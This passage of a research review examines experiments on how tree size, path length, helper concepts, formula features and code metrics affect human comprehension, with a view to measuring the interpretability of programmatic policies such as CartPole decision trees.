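That result counts against the idea that trees are the natural choice for readability, but it provides little evidence about how large a readable tree can be. A table usually repeats conditions that appear only once near the root of a tree, so it can contain more text than a tree for the same decisions. If the tables in this experiment did, the format that worked best had more text than the trees.

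An older Slovene experiment found the opposite ranking of formats. Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič (1995), in *Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju*, tested 266 school and university students on rules from a program that helps with complicated decisions, such as allocating housing loans. Each person saw the rules in one of four formats and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers scored each format by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 means every answer was right and 0 means half were.

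| Format | Score | Equivalent share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.55 | 78% |
| Tables of rules | 0.32 | 66% |
| Three-dimensional graphs | 0.26 | 63% |
| Weights for each criterion | −0.07 | 47% |

The weights were at a disadvantage because they contain much less detail than the other formats. Trees were the only format whose score did not drop substantially for the more complex rules, which used three attributes instead of two.

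Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues attribute this to readers being able to go straight from the root to the right leaf without looking over the rest of the tree, which helps more as the rules get more complex. This fits the later finding that extra leaves have little effect when the answer is near the root. But the experiment doesn't show that trees stay readable however large they get, because it only went from two attributes to three and asked different questions about the two versions.

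The experiments may have ranked trees and tables differently because they used different kinds of tables. A table of rules may use symbols for "any value" or "better than or equal to", as the Slovene tables did, and readers then have to check several rows to find the one that applies. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the tables that did well in the 2011 experiment were "single-hit" tables, in which only one entry applies to each case. The categories "table" and "tree" are both too broad for predicting which will be easier.

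### When people preferred deeper trees

*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants gave higher ratings to larger trees. The participants were 57 psychology students at Cardiff University, who learned to predict which of two regions a wine came from using seven measurements, such as alcohol content and colour intensity. The researchers told them that an AI system could do this almost perfectly. Three groups also saw a tree that approximated the AI system, with a different depth for each group (one, two or three), while a fourth group saw no tree.

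Each group classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without. The groups that had a tree then took another test without it. At several points, the students rated their understanding of the AI system and their trust in it on nine-point scales.

The three groups with a tree had very similar accuracy, and all were more accurate than the group without one. Students with the deepest tree took about three times as long per wine as those with the shallowest, and most of the increase came between depths two and three. Yet the students with deeper trees rated their understanding higher (F(2,41) = 12.21, p < 0.001) and trusted the AI system more (F(2,41) = 4.29, p = 0.02).

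On the time taken, this agrees with the animal survey. The ratings point the other way, and there are good reasons why they might.

The trees were surrogates for the AI system, so their depth affected both how closely they matched it and how long they took to read. A tree with a single test can only roughly approximate a system that uses seven measurements. Students who had heard that the system was nearly perfect could reasonably doubt an explanation that ignored six of those measurements. Students with a tree of depth one or two trusted the AI system less than students with no tree.

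This trade-off doesn't arise when the tree itself is the policy, so the Cardiff result matters most for papers that keep a neural network as the policy and use a small tree to explain it.

The questions also help explain the ratings. Zhang and colleagues combined seven answers into their score for understanding. Two of the seven asked how complete and how detailed the tree's explanation was, and a deeper tree is more detailed. All seven answers were strongly correlated, so these two probably don't account for the whole effect. But a high score on this scale partly reflects how much participants thought the explanation contained, rather than whether they felt they knew what the system would do.

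Accuracy would have been a better test of understanding, but Zhang and colleagues think the task was too easy to show a difference. They stressed accuracy over speed, so students with deeper trees took the time they needed. The groups were also small, about 14 people each, and the trees covered only three depths. Zhang and colleagues expect the benefit of extra depth to end at some point as readers get tired or make mistakes.

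Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, also found no general preference for shorter rules in about 3,000 judgments. A longer explanation can therefore be rated more convincing even though it is slower to use.

### Does easier simulation help people catch mistakes?

Many people want an interpretable model so that they can notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether interpretability helps with this, using models that estimate New York apartment prices. The models were weighted sums of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the model's estimates. The two models gave practically the same estimates, so the researchers could change the size of the formula without changing its behaviour, a control that user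 tests of policies have lacked.

As expected, people who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse than people who saw none at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The second result shows that people who can simulate a model can still miss its mistakes. Simulating the model only takes arithmetic, but catching a mistake requires noticing that the apartment is unusual and that the model's price for it is unreasonable. The result doesn't show that shorter formulas make people worse at catching mistakes, because it compares people who saw a formula with people who didn't.

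Bastani and colleagues needed a solver to find the fault in their Pong policy, even though it is a tree of only 31 nodes and is easy to trace.

### Predicting comprehension from several features

If size, path length and layout all matter, researchers could combine them. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*. They used trees in medical training to teach people to recognize when doctors should suspect cancer and order more tests. They aimed to find the most useful set of rules, because more rules teach the learner more but too many are overwhelming.

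In the experiments, characteristics of the tree correlated with how well people understood it. A model trained on these results to predict a person's comprehension from the tree was then used to choose trees for a new task about Crohn's disease. People understood the chosen trees significantly better and also classified cases better.

The predictions were useful for trees on a new subject, which supports a proxy more strongly than a correlation in a single dataset would. However, the participants had to learn rules well enough to make the decisions themselves, whereas a person reviewing a policy can usually keep it in front of them. Remembering eight rules is harder than following one of eight paths on a page, so the best size for teaching may be smaller than the best size for inspection.

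### Which policies do these results cover?

Roth and colleagues assumed that people would find a 7-node policy tree easier to interpret than one with about 20 nodes, or 4 leaves compared with 10 or 11. In the animal survey, Piltaver and colleagues had people compare trees with 4 and 10 leaves, and over 90 percent found the smaller one more comprehensible. People's opinions therefore agree with the assumption for trees of about these sizes.

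Xiong and colleagues' limit of eight leaves is also within the range of the survey. Vos and Verwer's limit of 16 is almost one and a half times the size of the survey's largest tree, which had 11 leaves. It would be surprising if the trend reversed between 11 leaves and 16, but the survey is not a basis for estimating how much harder a tree with 64 leaves is than one with 32, or for any conclusion about trees with hundreds of nodes, such as VIPER's on Atari Pong.

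A policy as small as the trees in these experiments can still differ from them in other ways. Participants in the animal survey answered questions like "does it give milk?", and most people already know which animals do. A CartPole policy might test whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.8 radians per second. Piltaver and colleagues recommend repeating their study in fields that rely heavily on numbers. The wine experiment used numbers, but its trees had at most three levels.

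The measure should also match the claim. For a claim that people can trace a policy's actions quickly, the best-supported measure is path length, averaged over the states the reader will ask about. For a claim that people will find the whole tree easier to understand, the number of leaves is a reasonable proxy for trees with up to about 11 leaves. There is much less evidence that a smaller tree leads to fewer mistakes. For finding faults, the apartment experiment suggests testing people on cases where the model is wrong, since their ability to predict its answers may be a poor guide to whether they would notice its mistakes.

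## Predicates, names and helper concepts

A leaf count doesn't distinguish tests that use familiar concepts from tests that use new ones. The number of distinct predicates counts a repeated test only once, but it still counts tests separately when they differ only in their thresholds. The CartPole staircase tree has 15 distinct predicates, but they all compare either the pole's angle or its angular velocity with a threshold, so there are only two quantities to learn. The version with the helper `tipping_right` has one distinct predicate, which is probably new to the reader. If new concepts take more effort than new thresholds, the number of distinct predicates can rank policies in the wrong order.

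### The cost of a new concept

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how long people take to use sets of rules about fictional aliens. The rules matched foods to an alien's circumstances in one domain and drugs to its symptoms in the other. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, and each question involved a different alien, which discouraged them from carrying over what they had learned.

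Participants did three tasks: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, checking one that someone else had made, and saying whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

The researchers ran three experiments in each domain and recruited 150 people per experiment, 900 in total. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes over one answer, which left 367 people, between 52 and 70 per experiment. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules.

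Some experiments introduced new concepts, which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks. A cognitive chunk is a newly defined concept that the reader must hold in mind as one unit. The rules either gave the concept a name or left its definition inside each rule that used it. Here is an invented example in the same style, with a named concept:

```
festive = weekend and sunny
if festive or calm then dairy
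if festive and sleepy then grains
```

The other version writes the concept out each time:

```
if (weekend and sunny) or calm then dairy
if (weekend and sunny) and sleepy then grains
```

The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Seconds, drug domain | Seconds, food domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
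| One more term in each output | 2 to 5 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| One more appearance of the input conditions | 2 to 5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Concepts left inside the rules instead of named | – | −13.0 | −7.9 |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This effect was statistically significant in both domains, as was the time saved by leaving concepts unnamed. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of lines and output terms were significant only in the food domain, but the p-values in their table indicate that it was the drug domain. This discrepancy matters little because the estimates are similar in both domains.

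Repeating the same conditions had no significant effect, which offers some support for counting distinct predicates instead of every occurrence. But the estimates are imprecise. In the drug domain, a rough 95 percent range runs from −1.3 to 5.1 seconds per repetition, so a repetition could add no time, or it could add more than an extra line does.

The study design may also partly explain the gap between concepts and lines. Readers needed every concept to answer correctly, but they could often skip an extra line once they saw that its condition didn't apply. Similarly, in the animal survey, extra leaves slowed people down less than extra tests on the path to the answer.

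The result for named concepts surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to help. They suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. A reader of the named version has to find the definition, check whether it holds, and then return to the rules that use it. In the example above, the conditions take 9 AST nodes with the name and 10 without it, so the version with fewer nodes can be slower to use.

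None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they may have dealt with harder rules by taking more time. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would turn some of these delays into errors. The type of question did affect accuracy. Participants made more mistakes when they had to work out the effect of changing a fact than when they only had to find a recommendation.

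### Family relations in Prolog

All the concepts in the alien experiments were new to readers. A helper concept might be more useful if readers recognize it. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested this using logic programs with and without invented predicates, which are helper concepts that a learning system defines for itself.

They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the average time people from S spend studying P before using it. Both measures depend on the population, so a program can be comprehensible to programmers but not to other people.

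The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each worked through four programs defining the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. All four programs had the uninformative name `p`. This is the great-grandparent program with its helper, in a plainer notation than Prolog:

```
p(A, D) if p1(A, B) and p1(B, C) and p1(C, D)
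p1(A, B) if father(A, B)
p1(A, B) if mother(A, B)
```

The helper `p1` means "parent". Without it, the program needs eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations.

Each student saw two programs with the helper and two without. Some students saw the familiar names `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. The researchers asked everyone to give each program a meaningful name, before or after answering seven questions about it. A typical question was whether the relation held between two people. The page with the first question showed the program again, so despite the definition, the experiment did not depend purely on memory.

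The textual complexity Sz(P), the number of symbols in a program, varied widely. The last column of this table averages the scores over all versions of each program:

| Program | Sz(P) without helper | Sz(P) with helper | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

Great-grandparent had by far the longest version but the highest average score. The ancestor program was much shorter and had the lowest. Its definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of another ancestor of Y. Only 32 of the 78 students recognized the relation. Everyone saw the programs in the same order, with ancestor last, so practice and tiredness may have affected the scores. Still, a symbol count would not have predicted that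 the ancestor program would be the hardest.

Average scores were higher with familiar names on all four programs, but the difference was significant only for grandfather, where the estimated gain was 1.55 questions out of seven (p = 0.03). This fits the animal survey, in which people preferred trees with meaningful names.

The helper had no general benefit. The closest it came was an estimated gain of 1.59 questions (p = 0.09) on great-grandparent, the program it shortened most. This gain appeared only among students who saw anonymous names and had to name the program after answering. With so many combinations of conditions, it could easily be chance.

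Students who correctly named a relation scored higher on questions about it. On the ancestor relation, they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name first did not generally raise their scores. Recognizing the relation may therefore reflect an understanding of the program rather than cause it.

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictional chemical reaction. They gave 22 students examples of the reaction and asked them to work out the rules. Only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After reading the four rules that a learning system had found, they averaged 5.24. A separate group that saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33.

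This is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine-learned program that they struggle to discover alone. But everyone read the same four rules, so it doesn't show whether they would have learned better from a shorter program.

### When a name saves time

Neither the alien nor the family experiments found that naming a helper makes a program easier to use in general. They differ on whether naming one does harm, but simple arithmetic can explain the difference.

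Suppose a reader needs L seconds to learn a definition, u seconds to read its name at each use, and r seconds to work through the full condition each time it is written out. With n uses, the version with the name takes L + nu seconds and the version that repeats the condition takes nr seconds. The name saves time only if n(r − u) is greater than L.

In the alien experiments, L was high and n was low. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and participants had to learn new rules for every question. In the great-grandparent program, the helper appeared three times and removed five of the eight rules. The students also answered seven questions about the same program. Most already knew what a parent was, so L was small once they recognized the concept.

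The experiments also measured different things. Lage and colleagues found a difference in time but no clear difference in accuracy, while Muggleton and colleagues' evidence on helpers comes from the number of correct answers. A helper could slow readers down without making them less accurate.

Readers can also learn the concept in advance. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people without programming experience to merge two sorted lists and to sort an unsorted one. People who learned merging first became better at sorting than those who learned sorting first.

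The corresponding programs show why. A sorting program has three rules if it can call a merging helper and five if it can't. The helper takes another three rules, so the complete program is longer with it, at six rules, but a reader who already understands merging has only three new rules to learn. The experiment measured how well people sorted, not how well they read these programs, but it supports the idea that a helper is most useful to people who already know it.

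### Counting pairs in tic-tac-toe

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied programs that choose moves in tic-tac-toe, so these programs are policies. They compared the output of two learning systems, MIGO and MIPlain. MIGO builds its strategy from basic operations that make a legal move and check whether someone has won. These are its rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves, in the same plain notation, with the first one simplified and descriptive names for the helpers:

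```
win_1(before, after) if move(before, after) and won(after)
win_2(before, after) if safe_1(before, after) and not safe_1(after, reply)
safe_1(before, after) if move(before, after) and not win_1(after, reply)
win_3(before, after) if safe_2(before, after) and not safe_2(after, reply)
safe_2(before, after) if safe_1(before, after) and not win_2(after, reply)
```

`before` and `after` are the board before and after a move, and `reply` is the board after the opponent's answer. The helper `safe_1` describes a move after which the opponent can't win immediately, and `safe_2` also rules out a win in two moves. `win_2` requires a move that satisfies `safe_1` and leaves the opponent with no safe reply.

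MIPlain has one extra primitive, `number_of_pairs`, which counts the lines where a player has two marks and the third square is empty. With it, the rules for winning in two or three moves become:

```
win_2(before, after) if move(before, after) and two_pairs(after)
two_pairs(board) if number_of_pairs(board, X, 2) and number_of_pairs(board, O, 0)
win_3(before, after) if move(before, after) and one_pair(after)
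one_pair(board) if number_of_pairs(board, X, 1) and can_block(board)
can_block(board) if move(board, next) and blocked(next)
blocked(board) if number_of_pairs(board, X, 0) and can_win_2(board)
can_win_2(board) if win_2(board, next)
```

X can win in two moves by creating two pairs while leaving O with none. O can block only one of them, so X completes the other. To win in three, X first creates a single pair, which O has to block, and then creates two.

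Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, O holds the centre and the top-right corner, and X is considering the bottom-left corner. To check this move with MIGO's rules, a reader has to imagine O's four replies and up to three X moves after each, which makes up to 16 future boards. With MIPlain's rules, the reader looks at the eight lines on one board. X has pairs in the left column and the bottom row and O has none, so the move wins.

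Program size would not show this advantage. MIGO's complete strategy for winning in three moves has five rules, while MIPlain's has seven, even excluding the code that counts pairs. MIPlain's longer program takes less work to execute because the new primitive replaces a search through future positions.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both the complexity of the program's description and the work of executing it.

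The description bound assumes that people learn rules by searching through possible programs. An explanation does harm if the number of possibilities is greater than

B(P, H) = mⁿ p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where p is the number of predicate symbols the program uses, m is the number of templates for its rules, and j is the largest number of conditions in a template. The last quantity, n, is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group H can comprehend. For the game, Ai and colleagues use m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. The bound is 1,024 for a group that can manage two rules and 1,048,576 for one that can manage four. With the other quantities fixed, a program exceeds the bound when it has more than n rules.

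The execution bound concerns working memory. Ai and colleagues estimate the load by adding up the symbols in every expression a program evaluates as it runs. A tic-tac-toe board adds 10, one for the board and one for each square. Generating a move adds 34, because both the old board and the new one appear in the calculation. An explanation brings no benefit if its load is at least as high as that of a solution with the fewest primitives, which here is MIGO's.

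They tested the theory with tic-tac-toe disguised as a game about capturing islands and resources. Earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test. All of them learned what a pair was and practised on nine positions with feedback. Half also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules, in words and pictures. Everyone then took a second test without the explanations.

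| Own moves needed to win | Rules in MIPlain's program | Less work than MIGO's? | Result of explanations compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | No significant difference |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Better (p = 0.028) |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The pattern fits the theory. The systems have the same rule for winning in one move, so the explanation saves no work. The rules for winning in two moves are short and save a lot of searching. The rules for three moves also save searching, but there may be too many to learn from a brief explanation, and people who remember only part of a strategy can do worse than people who work out each move themselves.

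However, this is weak support for a precise bound. There were only three sets of rules, and the longest also covered the hardest positions. Ai and colleagues estimated n from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe afterwards. This gave two rules for the online group and four for a group of students. They then used these estimates to explain results from the same experiment. A stronger test would estimate the limit for one group and use it to predict which explanations harm another. The student group was too small for this test because it had only nine people in the main comparison.

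The written answers also show that people can use a strategy without being able to state it. Explanations improved the online group's play in positions with a win in two moves, but only 2 of that group's 37 descriptions of those moves were high quality. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy.

In a later experiment, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Participants received no explanation, a concise one written by an expert, or a longer one written by language models. Among 144 people, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. An exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well found that the concise explanations helped on circuits, while the longer ones did not.

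Language models acting as judges had favoured the longer kind of explanation. The result is consistent with the description bound, but the explanations differed in content as well as length. The researchers also chose the subgroup analysis after finding no overall effect.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Some limits on program size are based on the limits of human memory. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold seven items in working memory, plus or minus two. Ai and colleagues describe an early system for learning chess endgames that applied this limit by allowing at most 7 ± 2 rules in the definition of each predicate.

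But Miller's items are chunks, and a chunk can contain a lot of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine chunks for someone who sees only letters but three for someone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

The chess system's limit partly allows for this, because it applies to each definition separately and a call to a helper can count as one unit. It therefore doesn't limit the size of the whole program. A definition with nine rules could call nine different helpers with nine rules each, for a total of 90 rules. It also doesn't limit the length of a rule, which might contain two conditions or twenty.

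Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) give a similar range as a reason to keep trees shallow in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*. They cite a different psychologist, Jacob Feldman, for the claim that people can understand logical rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on their ability. A rule's Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest equivalent formula, usually counted in conditions. Nemecek and colleagues limit their trees to a depth of four, which keeps each leaf's rule within this range.

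The cited limit doesn't apply directly to depth, though, because a long path can have a short equivalent formula. One path in the CartPole staircase chain has nine tests but reduces to two conditions. The limit also doesn't cover the whole tree, which can have 16 leaves at a depth of four. Nemecek and colleagues also chose this depth for practical reasons, since the tree fits on a sheet of A4 paper and each leaf keeps enough data to train a further model.

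Practical reasons can also affect the choice of size for a policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* justifies its trees of depth three by saying, with a citation to Lipton, that people can easily follow their predictions. It does not appeal to a memory limit. That depth is also practical for the algorithm, which found optimal or high-quality trees within two hours but needed longer for some trees of depth four.

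Even if everyone could hold exactly seven chunks in memory, that would not imply a limit on the number of nodes. Someone tracing an action through a printed tree can forget each test after choosing a branch, because the page shows where to go next. A tree with hundreds of nodes may therefore require very little memory for a single action. A single node, however, can contain a weighted sum, which requires the reader to remember a running total. Memory matters more when a reader tries to understand the whole policy, but the load then depends on how well they can group its parts.

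In the tic-tac-toe example, a reader who knows about pairs can remember the winning position as two facts: X has two pairs and O has none. A reader without that concept has to keep track of several lines and possible replies. The number of chunks in the same board would differ between these readers, so nobody could calculate from the program alone whether it stays within a limit measured in chunks.

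## Evidence from formulas and ordinary code

Programmatic policies contain arithmetic, loops and function calls, which the tree experiments do not cover. Evidence on how people handle these comes from a survey about mathematical formulas and from experiments with programmers.

### A score fitted to survey answers

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested people on formulas and fitted a score to their answers. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

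Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four tested simulatability by asking respondents to pick a formula's graph or the value closest to its output. One question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other four tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is defined everywhere. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

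The survey drew 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, from the researchers' own institutes, a Reddit forum about mathematics, and Twitter. Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four features of the formula and kept the 73 groups with at least ten answers. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted this equation to the results:

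score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

Here ℓ is the formula's length, counted as its variables, constants and operations, n_o is the number of operations, and n_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations (those other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). n_naoc counts the times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another. The score is a percentage, and 100 would mean that everyone answered correctly with full confidence.

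These three expressions all have length 5. The first is the weighted sum from the CartPole rule, where a is the angle and v is the angular velocity.

| Expression | Operations | Non-arithmetic operations | Nested pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.5 × v | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| sin(a) + cos(v) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
| sin(cos(a + v)) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |

These expressions have the same AST size but different scores. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Taking the sine of an expression lowers the score by 4.1 points, more than adding four variables would, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a cosine.

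The equation is only moderately accurate. On groups left out of the fitting, it explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26 percent. The best and worst expressions in the table differ by 12 points, so the score is weak evidence about any one pair of formulas. The equation also can't separate the effects of length and operations well, because longer formulas usually have more operations. Like AST size, the score doesn't change when a constant goes from 0.5 to 0.4837219.

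### The score as a target for a search

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in an evolutionary search for formulas that fit data. This kind of search keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. They compared this search with an otherwise identical one that minimized formula length instead of using the score.

The two targets led to different formulas. On three of the 13 datasets, some formulas found with the new score were about twice as long as their counterparts from the other search but lost about half as many points. Among the more accurate formulas, those found with the new score also had significantly lower errors on new data for nine datasets. Virgolin and colleagues think this is because the search with the new score kept a wider variety of candidates.

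However, they judged the readability of the resulting formulas by looking at them and did not test readers again. The experiment therefore shows that the score works well as a search target, but not that people find these formulas easier to use than the shorter ones.

The score can also be applied to policies produced by evolutionary methods. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method by Custode and Iacca that evolves the tests in a decision tree and uses Q-learning, which estimates future rewards, to assign an action to each leaf. Genetti (2025) applies this kind of two-level search to supply-chain decisions in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*.

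Such trees are hard to score with the equation because the survey's formulas contained no `if` statements or comparisons, so someone has to decide whether these count as non-arithmetic operations. The CartPole staircase tree has an AST size of 76, with 15 `if` statements and 15 comparisons. If both count as ordinary arithmetic, it scores 48.9. If only the `if` statements count as non-arithmetic, the tree has 15 non-arithmetic operations and 14 nested pairs, and its score falls to −65.1, which is impossible for a percentage.

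The equation also does not include path length, so the balanced and chain versions of the staircase get the same score. Virgolin and colleagues suggest studying decision trees in future work, which would need a new survey with questions about trees.

### 121 metrics and 50 Java methods

The best-known test of size counts for ordinary code had a negative result. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 metrics, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, and measures of names, comments, documentation and the reader's experience.

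The researchers chose 50 methods (named blocks of code) from ten popular Java systems, each with 30 to 70 lines, excluding blank lines and comments. The 63 participants included 13 professional developers, and most of the others were bachelor's students. Each person read up to eight methods, for a total of 444 readings, and could look up other code or search the web. When participants said they understood a method, the website hid it and showed three questions about the meaning of a name, a call to the system's own code, and the use of an external component.

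Scalabrino and colleagues removed metrics that largely duplicated others, which left 73. None of these had a correlation stronger than 0.16 with any measure of understanding, and 51 stayed below 0.1 on every measure. These figures are Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and usually gives lower values than the ordinary correlation coefficient. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.16 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.25, which is still weak.

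The correlations might be so low for two reasons. All the methods had a similar length, so the experiment could not measure how much harder a method of 500 lines is than one of five. Readers also differed a lot, and a metric based only on the code can't predict those differences. The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method (a variance of 0.13) than between methods read by the same person (0.12).

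Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They said they understood the method in about 69 percent of readings, but in about 20 percent of all readings they said this and answered fewer than two of the three questions correctly. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that ask people to rate how understandable a model is.

Combining metrics helped somewhat. A linear regression's predictions correlated at 0.35 with the share of correct answers. The best model for predicting whether someone would get at least two answers right was wrong 33 percent of the time. Trockman and colleagues had reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 324 readings, and also found a small but significant correlation between features of the code and understanding.

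It is still unclear whether other counts add anything once length is known. The features that Scalabrino and colleagues' selection procedure chose for two or more measures of understanding include the number of parameters, the longest line and the reader's experience with Java, but not lines of code. But the procedure first removed metrics that overlapped strongly, so it may have dropped lines of code in favour of a similar count.

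### Cognitive Complexity

SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, introduced a metric called Cognitive Complexity to directly measure how easy code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow of a program, such as a loop or an `if`, plus a point for each level of nesting around that break. An `if` inside a loop inside another `if` therefore adds three points.

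Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, tested the metric on data from ten earlier experiments. These contained about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code in several languages. The researchers averaged the results for each piece of code, calculated the correlation within each experiment, and then pooled the correlations:

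| Measure | Experiments | Pieces of code | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer to understand code with higher Cognitive Complexity and rated it as harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. The animal survey found a similar pattern for trees. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people make up for harder code by spending more time on it.

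The correlations are much higher than Scalabrino and colleagues', but part of the difference may come from averaging, which removes the differences between readers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also did not calculate these correlations for lines of code. Longer code tends to contain more `if` statements and take longer to read, so the correlation of 0.54 could partly or mostly reflect length. Their results don't show that Cognitive Complexity predicts reading time better than a line count would, although they call it the first validated metric based only on code.

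The metric also depends on how a programmer writes a policy. If we leave out any points for `else`, the balanced CartPole staircase scores 49. The chain scores 120 with nested `if` statements, but only 15 with `elif`, which keeps all the tests at the same level. The `elif` version scores lowest even though it chooses the same actions as the other two and usually needs more tests than the balanced tree.

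How well a metric predicts comprehension also depends on the reader's task. Kasto and Whalley compared several metrics with students' answers in a Java exam. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, they found that cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with how well students traced code to find its output, but they found no significant correlation for questions that asked students to explain in plain English what the code did. Tracing one action of a policy differs from understanding the whole policy in the same way, so the result suggests that a count can be informative about one and not the other, although the exam used only short, simple programs.

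### Measurements of brain activity

Brain imaging can show effort that doesn't appear in people's answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Peitek and colleagues scanned 16 students while they worked out the output of 12 short Java programs. The researchers measured how much activity fell in certain brain areas and used the drop as a sign of concentration.

Of the metrics Peitek and colleagues tested, lines of code had the weakest correlation with concentration. Students concentrated more on code with higher values of Halstead's measures, which count operators and operands, and of DepDegree, which counts how many earlier values each step depends on. Students seemed to concentrate less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. Peitek and colleagues warn that these correlations are very uncertain because the study used only 12 programs. Muñoz Barón and colleagues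 used the same data to test Cognitive Complexity and found a pooled correlation of 0.00.

Peitek (2022), in *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension*, returned to the question with a scanning experiment designed for it, using 19 participants and code of varying complexity. Common complexity metrics had only limited power to predict the effort of understanding code. One of the dissertation's main theses is that people often misuse these metrics in practice.

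Neither experiment settles whether any particular count is better than length, but the early results give a reason to test measures of how values depend on one another. A short policy can use the result of one calculation in several others, and a line count doesn't reflect that a reader has to remember that result.

### Repetitive code

The clearest evidence against line counts comes from code that repeats a pattern. Jbara and Feitelson (2014), in *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, had noticed that some very long functions in the Linux operating system were easy to follow because they repeated the same structure. They measured this regularity by reducing the code to its keywords and layout, then compressing it with a standard program. Repetitive code compresses well because the program stores a repeated passage only once.

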